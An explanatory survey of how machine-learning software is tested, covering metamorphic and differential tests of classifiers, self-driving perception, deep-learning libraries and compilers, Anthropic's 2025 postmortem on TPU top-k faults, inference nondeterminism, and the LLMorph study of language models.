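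The relations detected 19 of 24 mutants of the nearest-neighbours program and 20 of 26 of naive Bayes. Seven of the 11 undetected mutants had changes in code that the tests never ran. *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (2019) used 709 mutants of Weka's nearest-neighbours program, all with changes in code that the tests did run, and found the relations significantly less effective. In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, shuffling the attributes detected all six usable mutants of another classifier, but all six had the same kind of fault, reading the labels from the wrong column of the data file.

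These checks are harder for neural networks because training normally starts from random weights. If the tester shuffles the inputs and trains again, the new network may give different answers even though the code is correct. The tester can prevent this by reusing the same starting weights, shuffled to match the inputs, but still has to allow for rounding. A fault may also be in the library that does the arithmetic, which needs its own tests.

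### Searching for inputs that divide three networks

To look for errors that a network has learned, the tester changes only the network's input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) did this by differential testing, using three networks for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, naming the object in a photograph, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps.

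Accurate networks agree on most ordinary inputs, so DeepXplore alters inputs until the networks disagree. It starts with an input that all three classify alike, for example as a car, and picks one network to mislead. Let F₁(x), F₂(x) and F₃(x) be the probabilities that the networks assign to "car" for the image x. If the third network is the target, DeepXplore changes x to increase

F₁(x) + F₂(x) − λ₁F₃(x) + λ₂N(x).

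The first three terms keep two networks confident while lowering the confidence of the third. N(x) is the output of a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) that the tests have not yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each aim counts. The method calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect this total, adjusts the pixels to raise the total, and repeats. Training uses much the same calculation but keeps the images fixed and changes the weights.

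The last term is meant to raise *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a threshold. Ordinary code coverage is almost useless here because ten random inputs ran every line of each network's code but activated at most 34% of its neurons.

DeepXplore limits its changes to an input so that the right answer stays the same. It can brighten or darken a whole image, or cover small parts of it with black rectangles, like dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can only add entries to the file that declares an app's components and permissions, which leaves the app's code intact.

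DeepXplore started from 2,000 inputs per network and found between 789 and 2,000 that caused a disagreement. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker.

These networks were small by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. They are also not failure rates, because the search was designed to find disagreements. Pei and colleagues warn that the number of images that cause disagreements is a poor measure of a test's quality, because a tester can produce many with the same cause by slightly altering one. In one trial on handwritten digits, rewarding neuron coverage reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776 but made the images more varied.

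The three steering networks were also variants of one design that Pei and colleagues trained on the same driving data, so they probably share errors that comparing them cannot reveal.

### Rain, fog and the steering angle

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network at a time. The team tested three that had placed second, third and sixth in a competition, run by the online school Udacity, to work out steering angles from camera images. DeepTest alters the images in nine ways, including changing the brightness and contrast, blurring them, rotating them slightly, and adding artificial rain and fog.

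In principle, the car should steer at the same angle in the rain as in the dry. But a driver can safely steer slightly more or less, so requiring equal angles would cause many false alarms. Tian and colleagues instead require that

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ is the human label for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images. A larger λ gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

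The Chauffeur network has a published MSE of 0.06, on a scale where 1 is the car's maximum steering angle of 25 degrees. With λ = 5, the network can differ from the human label by √0.3, or about 14 degrees, before DeepTest reports a violation. At that setting, the three networks together produced 4,448 violations for rain and 741 for fog.

This isn't a pure metamorphic relation, because it uses a known answer for the original image. If the network was already 15 degrees off in dry weather and the rain changed nothing, DeepTest would still report a violation. The images that violated the relation had an average squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals, and Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that these images probably show real errors. But DeepTest selects images because the network's angle is far from the label, so their error was bound to be large.

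### Obstacles that disappeared

The Udacity networks were competition entries, but in early 2018 two researchers tested Apollo, software from the Chinese company Baidu that was driving real cars. Apollo uses *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of more than 100,000 points for each frame. The software uses a map to discard points outside the *region of interest*, which is the road surface and junctions. A neural network then searches the remaining points for obstacles, and another step draws a box around each obstacle.

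An insect or a speck of dust far from the road should not stop Apollo from detecting a pedestrian on the road. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in a frame, and O′ is the set it finds after the tester adds points outside the region of interest, O′ must contain every obstacle in O. The researchers checked only that O′ had at least as many obstacles as O, which is easier to program but misses cases where Apollo stops detecting one obstacle and reports a false one.

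They took frames that Baidu's engineers had recorded on the road, and scattered extra points at random outside the region of interest. They ran 1,000 pairs of frames for each number of points:

| Points added | Pairs in which Apollo found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

Adding just ten points to one frame made the system stop detecting a pedestrian, and adding 1,000 to another made it stop detecting three cars. Baidu's team confirmed that this could happen and suggested *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of the data to the training set.

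That reply treats the problem as something the network had learned. But according to Apollo's documentation, the software removed points outside the region of interest before the network ran. If it had removed all the added points, the network's input would not have changed, so the cause might have been ordinary code that ran before the network. The researchers had tested the filter, the network and the box-drawing step together, so the violations alone could not show which part caused them.

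Later tests found similar weaknesses in other sensors and models. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, changed the brightness of parts of a driving scene and found that Apollo's camera software detected obstacles inconsistently. *LiRTest* applies simulated weather and geometric changes to lidar data.

### When the right answer changes too

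Adding points far from the road cannot change which obstacles are on it, but many changes to images may change the right answer. If DeepTest rotates a picture of a road by 30 degrees, the right steering angle may change, and nobody can say by how much without looking at the picture. Tian and colleagues therefore keep a simple transformation, such as rotation or blurring, only if the network's average error on the altered images stays within a small margin, ε, of its error on the originals. With ε = 0.03 and λ = 5, these transformations produced 330 violations.

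This filter can also hide real faults. If a network steers badly on nearly all slightly blurred images, its average error will rise and DeepTest will discard blurring as an invalid transformation. The calculator experiment had the same weakness, because it used a program's own behaviour to decide which relations apply to that program. Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to rain and fog, which they assumed should never change the steering angle. That avoids hiding faults, but heavy enough artificial rain could make the road impossible for anyone to see.

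Sometimes the original image has no single right answer. Seca's example is a picture of a bucket of oranges. If one network answers "bucket" and another "oranges", a differential test will report a disagreement, although neither is wrong. Cropping the picture could make one network switch between the two answers. Researchers have used such disagreements to find ambiguous labels in the data, but such disagreements don't show that either network is faulty.

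Testers can also change something by accident. Researchers testing a simulated drone rotated everything around it except the sun, and in some positions a shadow fell across the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing. The relation required the scenes to be equivalent, and the shadow meant they weren't. But real landing pads have shadows too, so the researchers improved the vision sensor.

False alarms make up a larger share of violations as networks improve. Suppose a tester alters 10,000 images, and the right answer changes for 100 of them. A network that wrongly changes its answer on 1,000 of the others will produce about 1,100 violations, of which about 9% are false alarms. A better network that wrongly changes its answer on only 50 of the others will produce about 150 violations, of which about two-thirds are false alarms.

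Testers can estimate this share by having people label a random sample of the altered images without seeing the network's answers. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If people find that 20 of 100 sampled violations are false alarms, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 29%.

### Bug count or error rate?

Tian and colleagues regard a network's errors in unusual conditions as equivalent to logic bugs in ordinary software. There is a good case for this, because a car that turns into a guardrail has failed whether the cause is its code or its weights. The relation tested on Apollo also followed from Baidu's own description of the software, so a single violation showed that something was wrong.

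The case against counting violations as faults is that statistical models are expected to make some mistakes. A developer who accepts a network with 95% accuracy already expects it to be wrong on one image in 20, and finding some of those images doesn't show that anyone made an error in building it. The number of violations also depends on how many images the tester tries and on settings such as λ. Testers of five other lidar models reported 181,547 inconsistent behaviours, which are very unlikely to be that many separate faults. On this view, the result measures *robustness*, or how well a model's answers withstand changes that shouldn't matter. This kind of testing also overlaps with security research. *RobOT* (2021) notes that several studies generate their tests with adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that fool a network.

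Mutation testing faces a similar problem. In ordinary software, a mutant imitates a programmer's mistake, but nobody writes a network's weights by hand, so it is unclear what a mutant of a trained network imitates. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem question how closely current methods for deep learning match the original idea of mutation testing.

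If the relation is valid, each violation involves at least one wrong output, so a violation rate of v means that at least v/2 of all the outputs are wrong. In the Apollo test with 1,000 added points, at least 335 of the 2,000 outputs were wrong, although nobody had labelled the obstacles. Some of the wrong outputs may have been for the original frames, if Apollo had detected an obstacle that wasn't there.

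The bound doesn't cover errors that don't cause violations, and the violation rate doesn't measure how much worse a network becomes when conditions change. If a network gets 5% of the original images wrong and 5% of the altered ones, but never both images of a pair, it violates the relation in 10% of pairs even though its accuracy is the same on both sets.

A failure rate is therefore more informative than a count, but only if the tester also reports how the inputs were chosen, how strongly they were altered and how much difference was allowed. The Apollo figures come close to meeting this standard because they show how failures increased with the number of points, though real dust and insects may not be scattered as evenly as random points.

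### Repair by retraining

A programmer can repair the faulty nearest-neighbours program by restoring one instruction, and can explain why this corrects the distance for every input. The usual remedy for a network is to add the failing inputs, with the right answers, to the training data and train again. Tian and colleagues compare this to patching software. Pei and colleagues report that retraining on DeepXplore's images gave up to 3% higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of random or adversarial images.

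Those who see violations as bugs can reasonably call retraining a repair, since the network then makes fewer mistakes. But retraining can change any of the weights, so it may also make the network wrong on inputs it previously got right. Seca warns that a model with better overall performance can be worse on particular kinds of input, and recommends also checking each new model on a fixed set of hand-picked examples.

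Rerunning the tests that failed isn't enough either, because the network may have learned to handle only those images. The tester needs new images, preferably with a different kind of alteration. DeepTest simulated rain with Photoshop filters, and a network trained on such images could learn to ignore the filter without getting better at driving in real rain.

Retraining is also the wrong fix if the cause lies outside the network. If Apollo's filter was letting the extra points through, training the network to ignore them might have reduced the violations but left the faulty code in place.

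## How are deep learning frameworks and compilers tested?

A network with good weights can still give wrong answers if the software that runs it gets the arithmetic wrong. That software has several layers. A developer uses a *framework*, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, to describe the network as a graph of *operators*, which are steps such as multiplying two matrices or averaging neighbouring pixels. An operator library supplies the code, called a *kernel*, that carries out each operator on each kind of chip. A *deep learning compiler*, such as TVM, NVIDIA's TensorRT or Google's XLA, may first rewrite the graph to make it faster, for example by merging two operators into one. The kernels run on the hardware, which may be an ordinary processor (CPU), a graphics chip (GPU) or a chip designed for neural networks, such as Google's TPU.

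A fault in any of these layers can cause a crash, but it can also change the numbers without any error message. People expect a network to be wrong sometimes, so they will probably blame the model. Checking the output against correct labels doesn't reliably reveal the fault either, as Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) explain in *CRADLE*. Suppose a network has learned to misread a certain handwritten 1 as a 7. A correct library would output 7, but nobody knows that in advance. A faulty library might output 9, or by accident 1, which matches the label and hides the fault.

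### One model on several libraries

Pham and colleagues used Keras, a high-level framework that could run the same model on TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK or Theano. Their tool, CRADLE, runs a trained model on each of these libraries and compares the outputs. With the same weights and input, the outputs should be equal except for rounding. In practice, the outputs from Theano and CNTK always differed slightly, by from less than 0.0000000001 to 0.00001.

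No single tolerance suits every model. A digit reader that is 95% confident will keep its answer if its confidence drops by 15 percentage points, but a Go-playing network that is 60% confident may change its move. CRADLE therefore measures how much the difference affects the answer. For a classifier, it gives a library 16 points if the correct label comes first, then 8, 4, 2 and 1 for second to fifth place, and 0 otherwise. It reports an inconsistency if two libraries' scores differ by at least 8 on any input. For numerical outputs, such as steering angles, it uses

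|a − b| / (a + b),

where a and b are the two libraries' average errors, and the threshold is 0.2. If the right angle is 0 and the libraries return 0.4 and −0.1, the distance is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Both measures can miss disagreements between libraries because they compare each output only with the correct answer. If one library's steering prediction is 0.1 too far left and the other's is 0.1 too far right, their errors are equal and the distance is 0. Two libraries can also give completely different labels without a violation if neither has the correct label in its top five.

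One of the faults was in *batch normalisation*, an operator that subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small number ε to the variance v and divides by √(v + ε). The code for CNTK divided by √v + ε instead. With ε = 0.001, this changes the result by only 0.05% when v is 1, but makes it three times too large when v is 0.0001. The mistake caused one image classifier to give inconsistent answers for 580 of 5,000 photographs. For example, it correctly labelled a petri dish when run on TensorFlow, but labelled it an analogue clock when run on CNTK.

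A benchmark could easily have missed this fault. It also affected a model that identifies dog breeds. The model got different pictures wrong on the two libraries, but its accuracy was 29.9% on both.

Finding the cause of a disagreement was harder than detecting it, because classifying one image took 781 calls to library functions. CRADLE compares the intermediate results of each layer and looks for a sudden increase in the difference between libraries. If a layer's inputs differ by δ₁ and its outputs by δ₂, its score is about (δ₂ − δ₁)/δ₁. A layer that turns a difference of 0.00001 into one of 0.01 scores about 1,000. A later layer that passes the difference on roughly unchanged scores close to 0, even though its outputs are just as wrong.

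Pham and colleagues found 12 bugs, of which seven silently changed results and five caused crashes. Developers had fixed nine of the 12. Only three of the seven silent bugs were previously unknown, because the tests included older versions of Keras. The researchers sorted 104 distinct patterns of inconsistency into the seven silent bugs by hand, which took one to two hours per bug.

CRADLE needs existing models, which use only some of a library's features. LEMON, the tool in *Deep Learning Library Testing via Effective Model Generation* (2020), changes these models, for example by adding or deleting layers, and favours changes that make the libraries' outputs differ more. Both libraries should still compute the same output from a changed model, even though it may be useless for recognising anything. LEMON found 24 new bugs, of which developers had confirmed seven and fixed one. A larger difference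 isn't always stronger evidence of a bug, though, because a layer that multiplies its input by 1,000 also multiplies harmless rounding errors by 1,000.

The models LEMON generated also had limited variety. *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022) reports that they used only five more library functions than the original models, because any layer LEMON added had to leave the shape of the data unchanged. Both tools also test only trained models. *Muffin* (2022) added measures for comparing libraries during training and found 39 new bugs.

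### One operator on two chips

A tester can also run a single operator on a CPU and a GPU and compare the results. This requires no second framework, and any mismatch can be traced directly to that operator. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) used this comparison, along with crashes, to detect bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Its tool, Centaur, found 26 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 18. Seven of the 26 crashed the whole program.

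In one case, TensorFlow gave different results on the CPU and GPU. PyTorch used the same NVIDIA library on the GPU and gave consistent results, so the researchers concluded that the fault was in TensorFlow's own code. But developers of one of the two frameworks rejected one report of a CPU-GPU difference because they expected rounding to differ between the two versions, which relied on different numerical libraries (LAPACK and cuSOLVER).

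For some operators, a large difference between outputs may be harmless. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a vector v that A only scales, so that Av = λv for some number λ. If v satisfies this equation, so does −v, so two correct kernels may return vectors with opposite signs. The tester should check that each output satisfies the equation instead of comparing the vectors.

### Generating models for a compiler

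PyTorch normally runs each operator as soon as the program reaches it, which is called *eager* execution. A compiler processes the whole graph of operators before running it and can rearrange it, so its faults may appear only when particular operators occur together. Testers compare the eager output with the compiled output for the same weights and inputs. To test a compiler thoroughly, they need many different valid graphs.

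Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *NNSmith*, describe a tool that generates them. The data passing between operators are *tensors*, arrays of numbers with a definite shape, and each operator accepts only certain shapes. For example, a program can multiply two matrices only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. NNSmith builds a graph in these steps:

1. It starts with a placeholder and picks an operator at random.
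2. It looks for a place where the operator could fit, and asks a constraint solver whether any sizes would satisfy all the operators' requirements at once.
3. If so, it inserts the operator and repeats the process.
4. It chooses the actual sizes. The solver would tend to make every size 1, so NNSmith first restricts them to random ranges.

The last step matters because unusual sizes can expose faults that simple ones don't. TVM crashed on one graph that added a 1 × 1 × 48 tensor to another tensor, but the graph worked with a 1 × 1 × 1 tensor in the same position.

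An invalid graph can make a comparison between compilers misleading. PyTorch once exported a model in which one operator used a number type that the file format didn't allow for it. Most compilers would reject the file, but TensorRT compiled it and produced unexpected outputs. PyTorch was wrong to write the file and TensorRT was wrong to accept it, but the outputs weren't evidence that TensorRT had optimised anything incorrectly.

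Valid graphs can still produce values that aren't ordinary numbers. The square root of −1 gives NaN ("not a number"), and a very large power gives infinity. With random weights and inputs, this happened in 56.8% of NNSmith's 20-operator graphs. Correct implementations may handle such values differently, and the final output can look normal even if an earlier step produced NaN. Liu, Tan and their colleagues cite an estimate that up to 41% of earlier tools' bug reports could be false alarms for this reason.

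NNSmith avoids these values by adjusting the inputs and weights. For a square root, it adds up how far each input falls below 0, calculates which changes would reduce that total, makes them, and repeats until no input is negative. For 10-operator graphs, this succeeded 98% of the time and took an average of 3.5 milliseconds, compared with 83 milliseconds to generate the graph.

NNSmith then compares the compiled model's output with PyTorch's. If the outputs differ, it compiles the model again with optimisation turned off. If the two compiled versions give different outputs, the bug is probably in the optimiser, but if their outputs match, it may be in the converter that translated the model.

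The tolerance is relative to the overall size of the outputs and deliberately high, but it can't prevent every false alarm. For example, the *sigmoid* function approaches 1 for large inputs, so one version may return exactly 1 and the other 0.9999999. If the next operator rounds down, the outputs become 1 and 0. The researchers filter out such patterns. Running the model a third time in double precision can also help judge a difference. If the compiled output is much further from that result than the eager output is, rounding is less likely to explain the difference.

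NNSmith found 72 new bugs in TVM, TensorRT, Microsoft's ONNXRuntime and PyTorch's exporter. Of these, 55 caused crashes and 17 gave wrong results. In one of those 17, TVM simplified a calculation that divides a whole number by i, rounds down and multiplies by i. For 7 and i = 2, the answer should be 6, but TVM cancelled the division and multiplication and returned 7. Of the faults in the compilers' rewriting steps, 86% appeared only when several operators were combined, so tests of single operators would have missed them.

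### Equivalent graphs in one library

Wang, Lutellier and colleagues, in *EAGLE*, point out that often no second library implements the same function. They instead build two different graphs that should compute the same result and run both in one library. For example, if s and t are numbers and A and B are matrices, then

(sA)(tB) = (st)(AB).

The left side scales both matrices before multiplying them, and the right side scales the product. The two sides are equivalent by construction, as in the compiler tests described earlier, but the comparison needs a tolerance because they round at different points. ONNXRuntime also uses this rule to optimise graphs, and NNSmith exposed a bug in that optimisation. When B was a 1 × 1 matrix, ONNXRuntime wrongly treated it as a plain number and produced an invalid multiplication.

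*Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* extends metamorphic relations from single functions to whole models. This approach still misses a fault in a kernel that the two graphs being compared use in the same way.

### Crashes and silent errors

Bug totals may not show how many of the bugs are crashes, which can be detected without comparing outputs. DLMMM, the tool described in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025), tested TensorFlow, PyTorch and Huawei's MindSpore.

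| Tool | Crashes | Silent or numerical errors | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADLE (2019) | 5 | 7 | 9 fixed |
| NNSmith (2022) | 55 | 17 | 58 confirmed, 51 fixed |
| DLMMM (2025) | 19 | 175, including NaN | 16 crashes confirmed, 2 fixed |

DLMMM's count of 175 numerical errors is the least certain figure in the table, because all the confirmed bugs in the paper's abstract are crashes. NNSmith found a lower proportion of silent errors, but they may not be rare, because its high tolerance would miss small ones.

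Researchers are now testing for more specific risks. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) focuses on the compiler's optimisations, while *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) focuses on the boundary between the compiler and the platform below it. *ProCerDCL* (2026) aims to verify a compiler's optimisations probabilistically, without access to its internals.

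### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in its servers made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and aimed for the same answer quality on all of them.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The second fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked questions in English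 got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault was in the XLA compiler. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token, discards the least likely ones and picks from the rest at random. At *temperature zero*, it should always pick the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped that token, and they added a workaround.

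They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip ran them faster that way. To simplify, suppose the highest probability is 0.4003, which rounds to about 0.4004 in 16 bits. If one step uses the rounded value as the maximum and another selects only tokens whose unrounded probability is at least that high, no token qualifies.

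In late August, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in an operation called *approximate top-k*, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens. The operation may make mistakes about the least probable of these, which should hardly affect the answer. But for certain model configurations and *batch* sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

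The fault was hard to isolate because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers eventually produced a short program that reproduced the fault on a TPU but gave correct results on a CPU, and they sent it to the XLA team. This comparison of one operator on two chips showed that the program's logic was sound.

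By then, Anthropic had withdrawn the new code from Haiku 3.5, the model where it first saw the problem. It later did the same for Opus 3 and, as a precaution, for Sonnet 4, where it couldn't reproduce the fault. It also switched to an exact top-k operation, which was no longer much slower.

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but none captured what users were reporting. It says the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. A benchmark can miss a small fault because its score also varies by chance. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points, while a fault that ruined 0.8% of the answers would lower it by only about 0.6.

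A direct check of the operation would be much more sensitive. The output of approximate top-k should include the largest value in the input, whatever the batch size. A tester can check this on millions of random lists without a reference or a tolerance. But since this fault depended on the surrounding operations, the check would also have to run inside the complete compiled model. Anthropic's remedy was to develop evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and to run evaluations continuously on production servers.

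### When the same prompt gives different answers

A language model's answers are hard to compare because the same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero. Many people attribute this to GPUs, where parallel calculations may finish in a different order each time and so round differently.

Willison (2025) quotes a different explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines, which argues that the main cause is the varying load on the server. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum of the company's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, most kernels give exactly the same result when they run twice on the same data. But a server groups each request into a batch with whatever others arrive at the time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the batch size changes how a kernel divides up long sums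 and therefore how it rounds them. As a result, a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. If rounding reverses the order of two probabilities such as 0.4001 and 0.4000, the model picks a different token, and everything it writes afterwards may change. A test that compares whole answers would then raise a false alarm. The tester can avoid this by giving both systems the same fixed text and comparing their probabilities for the next token, though this again requires a tolerance.

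*Batch-invariant* kernels remove the cause by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels for matrix multiplication and two other operations, and used them to run Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on vLLM. vLLM is an *inference engine*, a program that serves a model's answers to users. LMSYS built on this work for another engine, SGLang. A tester can now send a prompt alone, send it again among other requests, and require the probabilities to match exactly. This test would expose a top-k fault that appeared only at certain batch sizes if it compared an affected size with an unaffected one.

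The new kernels are slower. In one test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, they increased the time for a task from 26 seconds to 42. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that developers have to write special kernels and that the slowdown applies to every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers. A company could use the slower kernels only for testing, but then it would not be testing the kernels that its users get. Exact repeatability also doesn't make a CPU and a TPU round alike, so comparisons between chips still need a tolerance. And a kernel that makes the same mistake at every batch size will still pass a repeatability test.

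## What do metamorphic tests show about language models?

Even if every kernel computes correctly, a language model can give wrong answers because of what it learned in training. Nobody can write down the right answer to everything people might type, so testers change the text and check how the output changes. They began with translation software in about 2018. For example, if a tester replaces one noun in a sentence with another, the structure of the translation should stay much the same.

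CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, includes two kinds of metamorphic test. An *invariance* test changes the input in a way that should leave the prediction the same, while a *directional expectation* test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding "The food was awful" to a restaurant review should not make a program rate the review as more positive. According to Zheng and colleagues, CheckList exposed basic failures in commercial language software.

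### The LLMorph study

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected metamorphic relations that other researchers had proposed and tried some of them on language models. They went through 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated their relations explicitly, and extracted 191 different relations for 24 tasks. Most of these relations require the output to stay equivalent when the input changes.

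Their tool, LLMorph, implements 36 of the relations. They used it to test GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and an open model called Hermes 2 on four tasks, with 1,000 examples of each from public datasets:

- answering a question about a passage;
- *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither;
- scoring how positive a text is;
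- *relation extraction*, which means naming the relationship between two people or things in a text.

LLMorph makes simple changes, such as typing errors, with ordinary code. For harder ones, such as paraphrases, it prompts a language model (Hermes 2 in this study). The study ran about 561,000 test groups in total across the three models, each group containing a source input and its follow-up.

One metamorphic relation is that adding spaces to the input should not change the answer. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt contained the passage "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", a question about which geological features glaciers form, and instructions to use only this passage and to write "unknown" if the model couldn't answer. GPT-4o wrote "unknown", but after LLMorph added some spaces it wrote "cirque". The right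 answer to this prompt is "unknown", because although glaciers do carve cirques, the passage doesn't say so.

Another relation is that paraphrasing the input should not change the answer. Hermes 2 is prompted to paraphrase the text and return only the result. In one test of natural language inference, GPT-4 correctly judged that a statement about a man performing did not follow from another statement, since he could have been playing at home. When given the paraphrased version, it judged that the statement did follow.

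LLMorph compares outputs differently depending on the task. Natural language inference has only three possible answers, so the two outputs must match exactly. Sentiment scores can differ by up to 0.1. For free text, a small language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and LLMorph calculates how similar the two lists are. Answers count as equivalent if the similarity is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4. Cho and colleagues chose these thresholds by inspecting trial data, and accepted that the test would miss a quarter of the real violations.

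### How often the relations failed

On average, 18% of the test groups violated their relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2. It was lowest for question answering (12%) and highest for relation extraction (32%).

Failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. One relation that almost never failed requires that if a statement implies two others, those two do not contradict each other. The one that failed 80% of the time swaps two people or things whose relationship has a direction. For example, if a model says that Charles I was the father of Charles II, it should say that Charles II was the son of Charles I. But "successor" would also be correct, and LLMorph might count it as a violation. Cho and colleagues checked at most nine of this relation's violations by hand, so the 80% is only a rough guide to how often the models were wrong.

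The datasets included correct answers, so missed faults could be counted too. Across all tasks, the source answer was wrong in about 37% of groups, but the relation failed in only about a quarter of those (10% of all groups). Natural language inference gives a cleaner figure because it needs no comparison of free text. The source answer was wrong in 29% of its groups, and the relation failed in about a fifth of those. A model that misunderstands a text will often misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way, so the relation still holds. However, 11% of all groups violated a relation even though the source answer was right. When such a violation is real, the mistake is in the follow-up answer, and an ordinary test on the labelled example would have missed it.

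The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Results for newer models are scarce. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as judges of refactorings, changes meant to tidy up code without altering what it does. Both models performed about as well after harmless changes to the code as before. For GPT-5.4, added local variables caused the most errors and added comments caused none. This suggests that GPT-5.4 is stable on that task, but doesn't show that it is stable on ordinary prose. The researchers also warn that the models' training data may have included the benchmark.

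### Three sources of false alarms

Cho and colleagues inspected 967 violations, up to three for each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. Because they sampled rare and common violations equally, the share of false alarms among all violations could be quite different. Earlier tests of translation software reported false alarm rates of up to 57%, so language models don't seem to have made the problem worse.

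The most common cause was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. In one case, LLMorph misspelled "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" as "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Synonyms can also alter the meaning. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should not change the label "positive". But if the model gives a score, as in LLMorph, a higher score for the second sentence would be reasonable.

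Other false alarms came from comparing free text. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the similarity score failed to match "unknown" with another wording of the same answer. In relation extraction, 24% occurred because the model gave two different answers that were both correct.

Random sampling is another cause, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a question has several acceptable answers, the model may give one to the source input and another to the follow-up, and the mismatch is a false alarm. If only one answer is right, conflicting answers reveal a mistake, but the tester may wrongly attribute the mistake to the paraphrase.

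Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failing groups nine more times. Across the ten runs, 62% failed at least six times and 28% failed every time. They concluded that randomness was not a major concern. But a violation that recurs can still be a false alarm, because a bad change to the input, such as a misleading paraphrase, is present in every run. Among false alarms with this cause, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults.

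### Repeating the unchanged prompt

A tester can measure the effect of randomness by running the same prompt twice and counting how often the answers differ. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Two runs of the unchanged prompt will disagree with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

A paraphrase that has no effect at all will therefore still produce violations 18% of the time. Now suppose the paraphrase reduces the share of "yes" answers to 80%. The source and follow-up answers then disagree with probability

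0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%.

Only the extra 8 percentage points are due to the paraphrase. With 1,000 questions like this one, a difference that large would be more than four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. With 100 questions, it would be about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

Counting disagreements doesn't work if the model answers "yes" to the original prompt half the time. Its answers to the original and the paraphrase will then disagree half the time, however much the paraphrase changes the model's behaviour. The tester has to run each prompt many times and compare the shares of "yes" answers instead. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeated runs, comparisons of whole distributions and tests of statistical significance, and note that many existing studies rely on one or a few runs.

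One of LLMorph's 36 relations leaves the input unchanged, which provides a baseline. This relation failed in 10% of groups, compared with 17% for paraphrasing. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the paraphrased groups contained a larger share of question answering and natural language inference. Still, more than half of the failures under paraphrasing might have occurred even if the input hadn't been paraphrased. Relations that changed capital letters, tenses, or singulars and plurals also failed in about 10% of groups, so those changes may have had little effect. These results cast doubt on the view that randomness was a minor concern.

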